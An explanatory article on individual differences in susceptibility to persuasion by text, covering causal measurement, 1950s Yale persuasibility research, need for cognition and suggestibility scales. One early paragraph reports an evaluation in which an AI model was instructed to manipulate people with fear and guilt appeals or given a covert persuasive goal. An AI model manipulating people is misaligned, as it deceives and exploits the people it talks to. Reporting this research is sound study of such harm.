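# Who is easily persuaded by text, and whether suggestibility explains it

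## What it means to be easily persuaded, and how it can be measured

Susceptibility to persuasion is the degree to which a person changes a belief, attitude or decision because somebody tried to change it. People seem to differ a good deal in this. For example, two neighbours may get the same fundraising letter, and only one sends money. Psychologists ran experiments in the 1950s to find out why. The question has become pressing again because large language models (the AI systems, trained on text, that run current chatbots) now hold written conversations with enormous numbers of people, and some of those conversations are meant to persuade. The reader is then dealing with a text-only interlocutor, meaning a person or program without voice, face or physical presence.

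People who are easily persuaded are often said to be suggestible, meaning ready to accept and act on suggestions, or to have an emotional temperament. Judging either explanation requires first deciding what counts as being persuaded and then finding a way to tell that it happened, which is harder than it looks.

### Persuasion, manipulation, compliance and suggestibility

Suppose Nora opens a chat on her internet provider's website to cancel her contract because a rival charges less. The person or program that answers is supposed to get her to stay.

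Persuasion means changing someone's belief, attitude or action by communicating with them. For example, the agent writes to Nora that she used 400 gigabytes last month and that the rival's cheap plan stops at 200. She looks up the rival's terms, confirms the limit, and stays with her current provider. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the other person's scrutiny.

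Now suppose the agent writes instead that her loyalty discount disappears in ten minutes, which is false. This is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness rather than by giving them reasons they can weigh. Philosophers disagree about where the boundary lies. One influential account, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), defines manipulation as hidden influence. That definition fits the false deadline but fits nagging and guilt trips poorly, since the target of a guilt trip usually notices it. Real messages also mix manipulation with reasons people can weigh. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session.

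Researchers also define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves the word for influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Their broader definition suits measurement better, because an experiment records how much people's views changed, not what kind of influence changed them. In their experiments on public policy, they told an AI model to use manipulative tactics in one condition and gave it only a covert goal in another. Manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first condition and 8.8% in the second, yet there was no significant difference between the two in how often participants changed their views.

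In a third version of the chat, Nora still thinks the rival's offer is better, but she types "fine, I'll stay" because forty minutes have gone by and she wants to get on with her evening. This is compliance, which means going along with a request or claim without necessarily believing it. According to *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026), people usually comply to gain an immediate advantage, such as getting an interrogation over with, or to avoid conflict.

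In the last version, the agent asks Nora how much faster her connection has been since the engineer repaired the line in March, although no engineer came. Nora is not quite sure but answers that it has been a bit faster, and a week later she tells a friend about the repair. She has accepted a suggestion. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* quotes the psychologist William McDougall's 1919 definition of suggestion as communication that leads someone to accept a proposition with conviction "in the absence of logically adequate grounds". The agent need not be dishonest, since the customer record may contain a mistake.

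Suggestibility differs in being a characteristic of Nora rather than of the chat. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* reports that the psychologist Ernest Hilgard used "suggestion" for the message and "suggestibility" for differences in how people respond to it "under comparable circumstances". By that definition, Nora is suggestible only if she accepts such repair stories more readily than other people who get the same question in the same position, so accepting one story isn't enough.

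All four chats can end with the provider's database recording that the customer was retained. *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* (Liuzza, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a person who privately accepts a suggestion may behave identically to one who merely goes along with it. Research on false confessions shows why the difference matters. Some innocent suspects sign a confession to end the interrogation, knowing they are innocent. Others sign one that looks the same but have come to believe they did it, as *The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) explains.

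Compliance and suggestibility overlap. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an early study of 119 adults, scores for compliance and for suggestibility under questioning correlated at 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a strong correlation for two psychological measures, but they are still far from identical.

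### Why nobody can observe the effect on one person

Nora stayed. Did the agent persuade her? Perhaps she would have stayed anyway, out of laziness.

The question has an exact form. Let Y be Nora's answer to some question, say how willing she is to keep her contract, from 0 to 100. Write Y(1) for the answer she gives after the persuasive attempt and Y(0) for the answer she would have given at the same moment without it. Her susceptibility to this attempt is the difference:

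susceptibility = Y(1) − Y(0)

We can't tell how much a chat persuaded someone from her answer afterward alone, because the effect also depends on what she would have answered without the chat. If she answers 70 and would otherwise have answered 65, the effect is 5 points. If she would otherwise have answered 30, it is 40 points.

We can only ever observe the 70, because Nora either had the chat or she did not. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, so the effect on that person can't be observed either. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

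An obvious way around this problem is to ask Nora for her opinion before and after the chat. Holland accepts that such comparisons work in some cases. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on can reasonably infer that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, as it was a second earlier. This inference assumes that the untreated value does not depend on when it is measured and that the first measurement does not affect the second. Both assumptions usually hold for a lamp, but they may fail for a person who has just rated her opinion. She may remember the number and stick to it, or think the matter over and revise it without any help from the agent.

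Asking people whether a message changed their minds is a worse alternative. Graham and Coppock (2021) tested this method in *Asking About Attitude Change*, using the case of Tony Cornish, a former Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some participants read about the accusation and then answered whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% answered "less likely", while 57% of Republicans answered that it made no difference. Other participants read Cornish's profile, with or without the accusation at random, and rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. The accusation changed the average rating among Democrats by only 0.02 points and lowered it among Republicans by 2.01 points.

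The self-reports therefore pointed in the wrong direction, probably because people used the question about change to express their current opinion. Democrats disliked Cornish and used the question to say so, although the accusation had hardly changed their opinion. This is one example with small groups (only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the question about change), but the pattern held more widely. Self-reported change pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons, a count that the article's later *Errata* does not change. When participants instead gave their present opinion and then guessed what it would have been without the information, the direction was wrong in 3 of 20. People therefore know something about what persuades them, but their own account of it is a poor basis for measuring vulnerability.

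### Comparing groups with a control condition

What researchers can do is give up on Nora and study many people like her. They assign some at random to the persuasive chat and the rest to a control condition, which leaves the persuasive attempt out. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the two groups would on average have given the same answers had nobody tried to persuade them. The control group's average can therefore stand in for the missing Y(0):

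average effect = average Y(1) in the persuasion group − average Y(0) in the control group

In Holland's terms, an average effect that researchers can estimate replaces an individual effect that they cannot observe.

The size of an effect depends on what it is compared with. Akbulut and colleagues had their control participants read cards that argued for one side, as the AI did. Their results therefore measure how much more a chat persuades than one-sided text, which is a tougher test than comparing it with no text at all. Persuasion can also be compared with chance. In one condition of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots tried to persuade subtly, and the least successful of five models had a persuasion rate of 28.7%. Chance alone would have produced 20%, so the model added about 9 percentage points.

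Measuring differences between people takes one more step, and leaving it out causes a good deal of confusion. Suppose participants in a study rate their opinion from 0 to 100, chat with a program that argues for one side, and then rate their opinion again. On average, ratings move 12 points towards the program's side among people who score high on some trait, and 6 points among those who score low. The trait appears to double a person's vulnerability to persuasion.

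Other participants, assigned at random, chatted with the same program about a different subject. They too answered the opinion question twice, and their answers also moved, by 8 points among high scorers and 2 points among low scorers.

| | Persuasive chat | Control chat on another subject | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on the trait | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Low on the trait | 6 | 2 | 4 |

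The persuasive effect is 4 points in both groups. High scorers change their answers more whether or not anyone argues with them, perhaps because they use the scale more loosely or guess what the researchers hope to see. The trait therefore predicts how much change people report, but not how susceptible they are to persuasion. If both groups had moved by 2 points in the control chat, the effect would have been 10 points for high scorers and 4 for low scorers. The trait would then have been a moderator, a characteristic that makes a persuasive effect larger or smaller.

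Even in a well-run comparison of this sort, the average effect doesn't show how much people differ in their response. An average of 4 points could mean that everybody moved by 4, or that half the people moved by 8 and the rest didn't move.

Comparing the chat's effect on high and low scorers also takes many more participants than measuring its overall effect. The overall effect is the difference between two averages, while the comparison uses four, each with its own random error. If the four groups are equal in size and each group's average has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 point, the standard error is 1 point for the overall effect and 2 points for the difference between the two groups' effects. A study needs four times as many participants to measure that difference as precisely as the overall effect. A trial large enough to show that a message works may therefore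 be far too small to show on whom it works best, and a finding of "no significant difference between personality types" from such a trial is weak evidence that there is none.

### What suggestibility would have to do to explain vulnerability

According to *The spread of mind* (2025), a review of how feelings, symptoms and behaviour pass from person to person, suggestibility may be the central psychological basis of all these kinds of influence. If the same is roughly true of written persuasion, suggestible readers should be the ones who are persuaded by a chatbot or a letter. That claim has to pass four tests, and passing one gives little reason to expect it to pass the others.

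For suggestibility to explain who is easily persuaded, it first has to be one stable trait. A person who scores high on one measure of it should score high on the others, and should do so again next year. Researchers often take this for granted. *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding*, a meta-analysis of studies in which people expect harm and then feel it, describes most work in that field as implicitly assuming a uniform construct. But Liuzza and colleagues find little agreement on whether suggestibility is one trait or several, such as responding to a hypnotist's instructions and accepting misleading questions. Questionnaires can blur the concept further. Theirs counted agreement with "I can be convinced by a good argument" towards a person's suggestibility, even though suggestion is supposed to work without good arguments. If suggestibility covers several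 unrelated traits, the claim that suggestible people are easily persuaded has no definite meaning until someone specifies which trait.

The trait must also predict how people respond to persuasion, with high scorers moving further than low scorers after researchers subtract the movement in a control condition with no persuasion. Researchers have to measure the trait separately from the persuasive episode. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because they would call Nora suggestible on the grounds that she gave in, and then say she gave in because she is suggestible.

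A large enough study can detect the effect of a trait that hardly matters. Statisticians often square a trait's correlation with an outcome to get the share of differences in the outcome that the trait accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4% and one of 0.5 to 25%. Suppose suggestibility correlated at 0.2 with susceptibility, and both followed bell-shaped distributions. Of every 100 people in the more suggestible half, about 56 would also be in the more susceptible half, compared with 50 if the two traits were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.5, the number would be about 67. Nobody can compute this correlation directly, because individual susceptibility is unobservable, but comparing the gap between the effects in high and low scorers with the average effect gives a fair idea of its size. If a message moves suggestible people by 5 points and everyone else by 4, suggestibility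 is a poor guide to who needs protecting.

Finally, suggestibility has to explain something that knowledge, confidence and situation do not. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a personality, so a suggestible group may differ from its comparison group in many other ways. Nora may have accepted the story about the engineer because she knows little about broadband, or because she distrusts her memory. Gudjonsson and colleagues note that in the first study of a widely used test of suggestibility under questioning, people who accepted more misleading questions tended to have less confidence in their answers, with a correlation of −0.29. The setting could also be responsible, including the late hour, an agent who keeps pressing, or whether any money depends on the answer. In research on compliance, *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Gudjonsson compliance scale* already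 distinguishes giving way in response to particular circumstances from giving way as a lasting trait.

A fair test of suggestibility compares people who know the same amount, feel equally sure and face the same message in the same setting. If the more suggestible among them still change their views more, suggestibility has an effect of its own. But if being suggestible is partly what makes a person unsure when somebody contradicts her, comparing only equally confident people removes part of that effect. How much a researcher should hold constant depends on what came first, which is a reason to measure knowledge and confidence before the persuasive attempt begins.

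## The search for a persuadable personality, from the 1950s

In the 1950s, psychologists at Yale University studied whether some people are easy to persuade in general, whatever the subject and whoever is arguing. They were looking for this trait, which they called persuasibility, rather than for suggestibility. Until then the group, led by Carl Hovland, had mostly compared messages, for example by testing whether a text is more persuasive when it comes from a trusted source. But people also differed a good deal in how they responded to the same text. The group collected its research on those differences in the 1959 book *Personality and Persuasibility*.

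In the opening chapter, *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, Janis and Hovland (1959) separated persuasibility from ordinary prejudice. Someone who already dislikes a politician will readily accept an attack on him, but this doesn't predict how she would respond to a toothpaste advertisement, because her readiness is bound to the topic. Other tendencies might be bound to a type of argument, a type of speaker or a medium. An "unbound" tendency would appear across all topics, arguments, speakers and media. Janis and Hovland imagined a separate equation for each kind of message, predicting from a person's characteristics how far that message would persuade her. An unbound trait would carry a sizable weight in every equation. They also warned that a trait could look unbound for years and then turn out to matter only for one-way media such as newspapers, not in conversation.

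### Ten messages and one score

Irving Janis and Peter Field, both members of the group, wrote a test to find out whether the unbound trait exists and gave it to 185 high-school students. Jones (1976) describes the test in *Sex Differences in Opinion Change*, a dissertation that used it again. Students first answer 15 opinion questions, three on each of five topics. They then read a one-page article on each topic and answer its three questions again. In a later session they read five more articles, arguing the opposite case on each topic.

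In the first booklet, the articles argued that the US civil defense organization should grow to 25 million people, that an all-out effort could cure cancer within two years, that the German president Paul von Hindenburg had been a great statesman, that radio stations should play less classical music, and that Jack O'Keefe, a fictitious new television comedian, was not worth watching. The second booklet took the opposite positions, for example that civil defense needed only about 2,000 people, that a cure for cancer was at least 30 years away, and that Hindenburg was a tyrant who had helped Hitler. Janis and Field thought that unfamiliar subjects would reveal persuasibility best, since nobody would have an opinion to defend. Arguing both sides also helped separate persuasibility from existing opinions, because a student who accepts first that Hindenburg was a great man and then that he was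 a tyrant is probably not following a political conviction.

Students could earn one point for each of the 30 answers they gave after reading an article, and only the direction of change counted. Suppose a student first says civil defense should have 1 million people, then says 3 million after reading the case for expansion. She gets a point. After reading the case for cuts, she gets another only if her answer falls below 1 million. An answer of 2 million earns nothing, because she might have drifted back towards her original answer without the second article.

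Students who yielded to one message tended to yield to others. Factor analysis, which identifies scores that rise and fall together, found a general factor across the ten messages. The test's reliability, meaning how consistently it ranked people, was 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results look like good evidence for a persuadable personality.

However, the figure describes the whole test. Jones reports that the raw coefficient was 0.69, which is the correlation between scores on two halves of the test. A full test ranks people more consistently than half of it does, because accidents average out, so Janis and Field applied a standard correction for length, the Spearman–Brown formula, and arrived at 0.81 for all ten messages. The same formula, run backwards, gives the reliability of a single message. If one message has reliability r, then ten have

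10r / (1 + 9r) = 0.81

and therefore

r = 0.81 / (10 − 9 × 0.81) = 0.81 / 2.71 ≈ 0.30

Starting from the figure of 0.69 for half the test gives 0.31 instead of 0.30, so rounding makes little difference. The calculation treats the messages as interchangeable, but they weren't quite, so 0.30 is best read as an average.

So how a person responds to one message is a poor guide to how they will respond to another. If scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 60 of every 100 students who yielded more than average to one article would also yield more than average to the next, compared with 50 if yielding did not depend on the person.

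This matters for the many studies that give each participant a single message. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with anything else, multiplying the expected correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. Suppose a perfectly measured trait correlates at 0.30 with general persuasibility. In a study with ten messages, the expected correlation would be about 0.27, and researchers would need about 105 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. With one message, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.16, and they would need about 290. A small single-message study would therefore probably miss a persuadable personality type even if one existed.

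A second problem with the 0.81, which more messages don't solve, is that the procedure Jones describes has no control group. Students who answer carelessly can pick up points on every topic, so the general factor may partly be a habit of giving unstable answers, which a test can measure very reliably.

Jones's own results suggest that the trait depends more on the topic than the Yale group hoped. Earlier studies with the test had found 16-year-old girls more persuasible than boys, and some psychologists concluded that society trains girls to yield. Critics replied that the test mostly covered topics that interested boys. Jones wrote two new versions, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. One covered the size of the army, black lung disease in miners, King Arthur, business news and a sportscaster. The other covered the number of nurses, breast cancer, Queen Elizabeth I,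 fashion news and a soap-opera actress. Each of 266 students at a rural Michigan high school took one of the three versions.

Jones expected people to yield more on subjects that interested them less, so boys should have been more persuasible than girls on nursing and fashion. Instead, boys yielded less than girls on those topics. Girls scored higher overall, but the difference came from boys yielding so little on the feminine topics. The test's reliability was 0.76 for the original topics, 0.63 for the feminine ones and 0.53 for the masculine ones. By the calculation above, single messages would have reliabilities of about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.10. These figures are rough, since each version had about 90 students, but all of them are below 0.30.

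### Low self-esteem, and why the results conflicted

The Yale researchers also looked for traits that went with high scores, and the best-known one they found was low self-esteem. Janis and Field found that students who reported feeling inadequate and socially inhibited were more easily persuaded. The explanation was that such people badly want approval, or fear disapproval, so they agree with a message to be on good terms with whoever wrote it.

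Two other Yale researchers, Robert Abelson and Gerald Lesser, developed a theory of how children become easy to persuade. In their view, a child who gains by agreeing with her parents, or suffers for disagreeing, learns to agree and then carries the habit to other people. They tested six- and seven-year-olds by showing them pairs of unfamiliar pictures, telling them which one an adult preferred, and asking them to circle their own favorite. They also proposed that persuasibility falls as self-esteem rises.

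The evidence for the theory was patchy. According to Jones, the correlations between such personality traits and persuasibility in Janis's studies held for boys but not for girls. Psychologists suggested that girls learn to yield so thoroughly that personality makes little difference, but they offered that explanation after seeing the result. Janis and Hovland also cite a 1957 experiment in which students swayed more by authority figures than by peers tended to be more self-confident than those swayed more by peers. This suggests that which people are persuadable depends partly on who is trying to persuade them.

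In 1968 the social psychologist William McGuire proposed a reason why findings of this kind kept conflicting. Before a message can change anyone's mind, she has to take it in, which means paying attention and understanding it. Then she has to yield to it. The chance that she changes her mind is therefore a product:

chance of change = chance of taking the message in × chance of yielding to it once taken in

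Janis and Hovland had already separated attention and comprehension from acceptance. McGuire's addition was that one trait can raise the chance of reception while lowering the chance of yielding. A person with low self-esteem may be too withdrawn or preoccupied to follow an argument closely, although she would give way to it if she did. A confident person follows it easily and sees no reason to give up her own view. With invented numbers, the result looks like this:

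| Self-esteem | Takes the message in | Yields | Changes her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

People with middling self-esteem are persuaded most, so researchers could draw different conclusions from the same underlying relationship, depending on whom they recruited. One who computed an ordinary correlation between self-esteem and persuasion across equal-sized low, middle and high groups would get exactly zero, and might conclude that self-esteem is irrelevant. Another who recruited only from the lower two groups would report that self-esteem makes people *more* persuadable, and a third who recruited only from the upper two would report that it makes them less so.

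On this account, the level of self-esteem that makes people easiest to persuade also depends on how difficult the text is. If a text is so plain that the three groups have chances of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 of taking it in, and their chances of yielding stay the same, they change their minds at rates of 0.81, 0.57 and 0.30. The group with the lowest self-esteem is now by far the easiest to persuade. If the text is very difficult and the chances of taking it in are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the rates are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.27, and the group with the highest self-esteem is the easiest to persuade.

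Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested the model in 1992 with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many separate studies. As McGuire had predicted, people with moderate self-esteem were more open to influence than people with low or high self-esteem. Those with low self-esteem seemed to have trouble taking messages in, while those with high self-esteem tended not to yield. This undermines the Yale claim that the lower people's self-esteem, the easier they are to persuade.

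The model also predicts a hump for intelligence, since a clever reader should understand more and yield less. But Rhodes and Wood found that less intelligent people were more open to influence than more intelligent ones. A defender of the model can answer that most of the messages were easy, so nearly everyone took them in and people differed only in yielding. That may well be true, but the same equation can produce a rising line, a falling line or a hump if researchers choose the reception and yielding rates after seeing the results. They can test the model only if they measure reception separately, or vary how hard the message is and say beforehand which group should change its mind.

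*Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) offered an older, rival explanation. It argued that competent people resist persuasion because they come up with counterarguments, and that how well they take in the message is unlikely to be the reason. On this view, persuasion depends on what readers think while they read, which McGuire's two factors do not describe in detail.

### Need for cognition and the quality of arguments

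Dual-process theories, which came to dominate persuasion research in the 1980s, hold that a reader can reach a conclusion through careful thought or by a shortcut. Chaiken (1980) contrasted systematic processing, in which people work through the content of a message, with heuristic processing, in which they rely on simple rules and on cues such as who the source is. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model instead describes a continuum from hardly any thought about the message to extensive thought. A reader's place on it depends partly on the circumstances. Noise, for example, can prevent a reader from thinking hard about an argument even when she wants to.

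Readers also differ in need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Researchers measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I prefer complex to simple problems". In *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, Briñol and Petty write that high scorers tend to base their attitudes on the quality of the information in a message, while low scorers rely more on simple cues.

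It may seem that people who enjoy thinking should be harder to persuade. The theory does not imply this. Suppose a town council wants to turn a car park into a weekly market and sends residents one of two letters. The strong letter reports that shops in three similar towns gained customers after such a change. The weak letter is equally long and carries the same official letterhead, but its main argument is that markets are a tradition. Support for the market might then rise by these (invented) numbers of points, compared with residents who got no letter:

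| Need for cognition | Strong letter | Weak letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Low | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Residents who like to think are easier than others to persuade with the strong letter and harder to persuade with the weak one. The others respond mostly to the length and the letterhead, which are the same in both. Averaged over the two letters, the two groups are equally persuadable. A study that used only the strong letter would make thoughtful people look gullible, and one that used only the weak letter would make them look hard to persuade. In the Yale group's terms, need for cognition is bound to the argument. It helps predict which message will persuade someone, but is of little use for predicting whether she is easily persuaded in general.

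Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris reported this pattern in 1983, and it became a standard finding, but it has replicated poorly. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications, covers the attempt by Many Labs 3, a project in which several laboratories repeated well-known experiments. Its 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but unlike in the original study, the difference was not reliably larger among people high in need for cognition.

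Petty and Cacioppo objected to details of that procedure, and Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu then obtained the expected pattern with a revised one. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that other researchers found the pattern again when they ran the revised version at nine sites with 1,219 participants, but it was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had found. It accounted for only about 2% of the differences in how persuaded people were. Need for cognition probably does make readers more sensitive to good and bad arguments, but knowing someone's score would only slightly improve a guess about how they would respond to a given letter. Researchers still measure need for cognition in trials of AI chatbots.

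### Broad personality traits and political arguments

Persuasion researchers had mostly studied narrow traits of this kind. Personality psychologists, meanwhile, had come to describe people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness to new experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). In *A Persuadable Type?*, Nai, Schemeil and Valli (2023) asked whether these traits predict who is persuaded by a political argument. They also studied three antisocial traits, the Dark Triad: narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of restraint) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

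In November 2018 they recruited 1,199 Americans online. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they supported slowing the economy to fight climate change, then read an argument, supposedly from an unbiased expert report, against the view they had just expressed. They judged how reasonable the argument was and rated their opinion again. Participants then repeated the procedure for free trade.

On each issue, just under half of the participants kept their original rating. About 43% moved towards the argument they had read, and between a quarter and a third of these crossed to the other side of the scale. Another 8% or 9% moved away from the argument.

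Nai and colleagues made a prediction for each of the eight traits beforehand, and only one was correct. Conscientious people were somewhat less likely to be persuaded, although the effect was clear only when the two issues were combined. Agreeable people, whom the researchers had expected to be more persuadable, were less likely to change sides once their opinions had begun to shift. Extraverts were more likely to do so, although they rated the arguments as less reasonable. Narcissists were persuaded more, but the researchers had expected them to dismiss opposing arguments. In the combined data, people higher in psychopathy were more likely to change sides. Openness, emotional stability and Machiavellianism predicted neither persuasion nor changing sides.

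Some of these associations are probably real, since chance should produce about one significant result in 16 tests and the study found five. But without a control group, the study can't separate persuasion from unstable answering any better than the Yale test could. If people sometimes pick a slightly different number for no reason, about as many should drift away from the argument as towards it. On that assumption, perhaps 8 or 9 of the 43 percentage points were drift. Nai and colleagues left out the participants who moved away because they suspected a different process was at work. This excluded drift away from the argument but still counted drift towards it as persuasion.

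This doubt applies especially to the result for narcissism. Most people disagree with unflattering statements about themselves, so a participant who clicks at random gets a high score on the antisocial traits. Random clicking also changes their opinion ratings. The study removed 19 inattentive participants using one check question, which probably missed others.

The findings of no effect also call for caution, because the questionnaire used only two statements for each of the Big Five traits and there were only two political arguments. If the two arguments behaved like the messages in Janis and Field's test, their combined reliability would be about 0.46, and any real correlation with personality would look about a third smaller than it is.

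Nai and colleagues estimated the effect of emotional stability on persuasion by comparing people who felt equally anxious about the issue and found the argument equally reasonable. But emotionally stable participants tended to find the arguments less reasonable, and an unstable temperament might change someone's mind partly by making her anxious about the issue. The comparison therefore shows only that emotional stability had no detectable effect apart from these two factors. It leaves open whether nervous people were easier to persuade because they were more anxious about the issue or because they found the argument more reasonable.

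## What suggestibility tests measure

The Yale group and its successors measured how much arguments persuaded people. Suggestibility research grew out of hypnosis, and its tests contain no arguments. A suggestibility score can therefore predict who will be persuaded by a written argument only if responding to suggestions has something in common with responding to arguments.

### The stiff arm

In 1959 the psychologists Ernest Hilgard and André Weitzenhoffer published the first modern standardized test of how people respond to hypnosis. The Harvard Group Scale, a version for testing many people at once, followed in 1962. A hypnotist, often on a recording, asks everyone to relax and close their eyes, and gives 12 suggestions during the session. For example, the hypnotist tells people that their outstretched arm is growing stiff and will not bend, then invites them to try to bend it. After the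 session, each person notes in a booklet whether an onlooker would have seen the arm stay nearly straight. If so, they get a point for that suggestion, and total scores run from 0 to 12.

The Barber Suggestibility Scale, from the 1960s, consists of eight suggestions that a tester can give with or without hypnosis. People who respond under hypnosis mostly respond without it too. Researchers therefore use the broader term "direct suggestibility" for the response to open suggestions of an experience. This trait is stable over time. When Carlo Piccione, Hilgard and Philip Zimbardo retested 50 former students after 25 years, the old and new scores correlated at 0.71.

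Someone who scores high on a hypnotic suggestibility test knows what the hypnotist is trying to do, has agreed to take part, and doesn't leave with a new opinion about anything. It isn't obvious why she should be quicker than others to believe a letter from the town council.

### The leading question

The forensic psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson was interested in witnesses and suspects who say false things under questioning. In the scale he published in 1984, a tester reads out a short story about a robbery, and the person repeats as much as she can remember, once immediately and again after about 50 minutes. The tester then asks 20 questions about the story, 15 of which are misleading. One might ask what color the robber's car was when the story contained no car.

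However the person answered, the tester now says firmly that they have made a number of errors and must answer the questions again, more accurately. The scale produces two scores. Yield is the number of misleading questions the person went along with in the first round, from 0 to 15. Shift is how many of the 20 answers the person clearly changed after the criticism. Changes in any direction count, so someone who corrects a mistake also gets a point. Adding the two scores gives a total from 0 to 35.

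People with the same total can be suggestible in different ways. Suppose one person accepts 10 misleading questions and then changes 2 answers, while another accepts 3 and changes 9, so both score 12. In a chat with the internet provider from the earlier example, the first would probably accept that an engineer had repaired her line in March. The second would reply that no engineer came, but would start to doubt this once the agent wrote that her answer did not match the company's records.

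Yield also depends on memory, because someone who remembers little of the story can't tell that the car in the question was invented. Shift may depend more on how a person copes with criticism, and perhaps on how anxious it makes them.

### Do the two tests pick out the same people?

If suggestibility were one trait, people whose arms stay stiff when a tester suggests it would also tend to remember a nonexistent car when a tester suggests it. *Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) collected 55 correlations between pairs of suggestibility tests from 18 studies of adults. It sorted the tests into direct ones, in which the suggestion is open, and indirect ones, in which it is hidden. Gudjonsson's scale is indirect, as are tests of sensory suggestibility, in which a tester might mention that people may feel a slight tingling after touching a warm light.

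The third column below gives the average correlation. The fourth gives its square, called shared variance, which is the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for. The last column restates the correlation in terms of people, again assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Pair of tests | Correlations found | Average correlation | Shared variance | Of 100 people in the top half on one test, number in the top half on the other |
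|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct | 37 | 0.62 | 38% | 71 |
| Both indirect | 5 | 0.73 | 53% | 76 |
| One direct, one indirect | 13 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 52 |

The last number would be 50 instead of 52 if the two kinds of test were completely unrelated, so knowing that somebody's arm went stiff is almost useless for guessing how she would respond to a leading question. The average of all 55 correlations doesn't describe any of the three kinds of pair well, though at 0.50 it could be mistaken for decent evidence of a single trait.

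Could the tests simply be too inaccurate to reveal a real connection? Random error does weaken correlations, as it did for persuasion studies with a single message. But direct tests agree with each other at 0.62 and indirect tests at 0.73, so they must be measuring something with reasonable consistency. Treating those two figures as the tests' reliabilities, the correlation between perfectly accurate tests would be

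0.07 / √(0.62 × 0.73) ≈ 0.10

which still amounts to only about 1% of shared variance.

A more serious doubt is that all 13 mixed correlations come from three samples, with 282 people between them. The published margin of error, roughly 0.01 to 0.12, treats the 13 as independent. Counting each person once widens it to about −0.05 to 0.19. Even at the top of that range, the two kinds of suggestibility would share less than 4% of their variance, so the conclusion holds.

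The figure of 0.73 for indirect tests is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five correlations behind it compare two versions of Gudjonsson's own scale, which use the same procedure with different stories. These four average 0.86. The fifth, between Gudjonsson's scale and a test of sensory suggestibility, is weak. The evidence supports a trait of giving way in interviews like Gudjonsson's, but not a general openness to hidden suggestion.

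The two kinds of test also differ in how they relate to intelligence and compliance. More intelligent people tend to score lower on Gudjonsson's scale, while direct suggestibility is unrelated to intelligence. Direct suggestibility is also only weakly related to compliance. Gudjonsson's scale, by contrast, mostly can't distinguish people who believe the false detail from those who are merely going along with the tester. Stein and colleagues even write that such scales primarily measure compliance.

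Psychiatric evidence suggests that Gudjonsson's scale and the hypnosis scales measure different traits. People with dissociative disorders, in which memory, identity or control of the body becomes disconnected from the rest of experience, score high on direct tests and about average on interrogative ones. People with psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, show the reverse pattern. If Gudjonsson's scale were a cruder test of the same trait as the hypnosis scales, a group that scored above average on one should also score at least somewhat above average on the other.

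The claim that suggestible people are easily persuaded can be about either the suggestibility that Gudjonsson's scale measures or direct suggestibility. The first is closer to the everyday meaning of "suggestible", as Stein and colleagues note, and Gudjonsson's procedure does at least involve someone trying to get a false statement accepted. But a high score can come from poor memory, lower intelligence or a wish to avoid conflict, as well as from a special readiness to believe. Scores for direct suggestibility have fewer alternative explanations, but nobody has established that direct suggestibility matters for text. For example, patients meet many suggestions in consent forms, and researchers know little about whether direct suggestibility predicts how they respond.

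### Asking people whether they are easily persuaded

Both kinds of test take time and a trained tester, so since the 2000s many researchers have used questionnaires instead. The best known is the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale, or MISS, which Roman Kotov, Scott Bellman and David Watson wrote in 2004. People rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the ratings. Some statements are about physical reactions, such as feeling cold when they see someone shiver. Others are about advertising or fitting in with friends. The persuadability subscale is about opinions and decisions, with statements about being easily influenced by other people's views or often changing their minds after a conversation.

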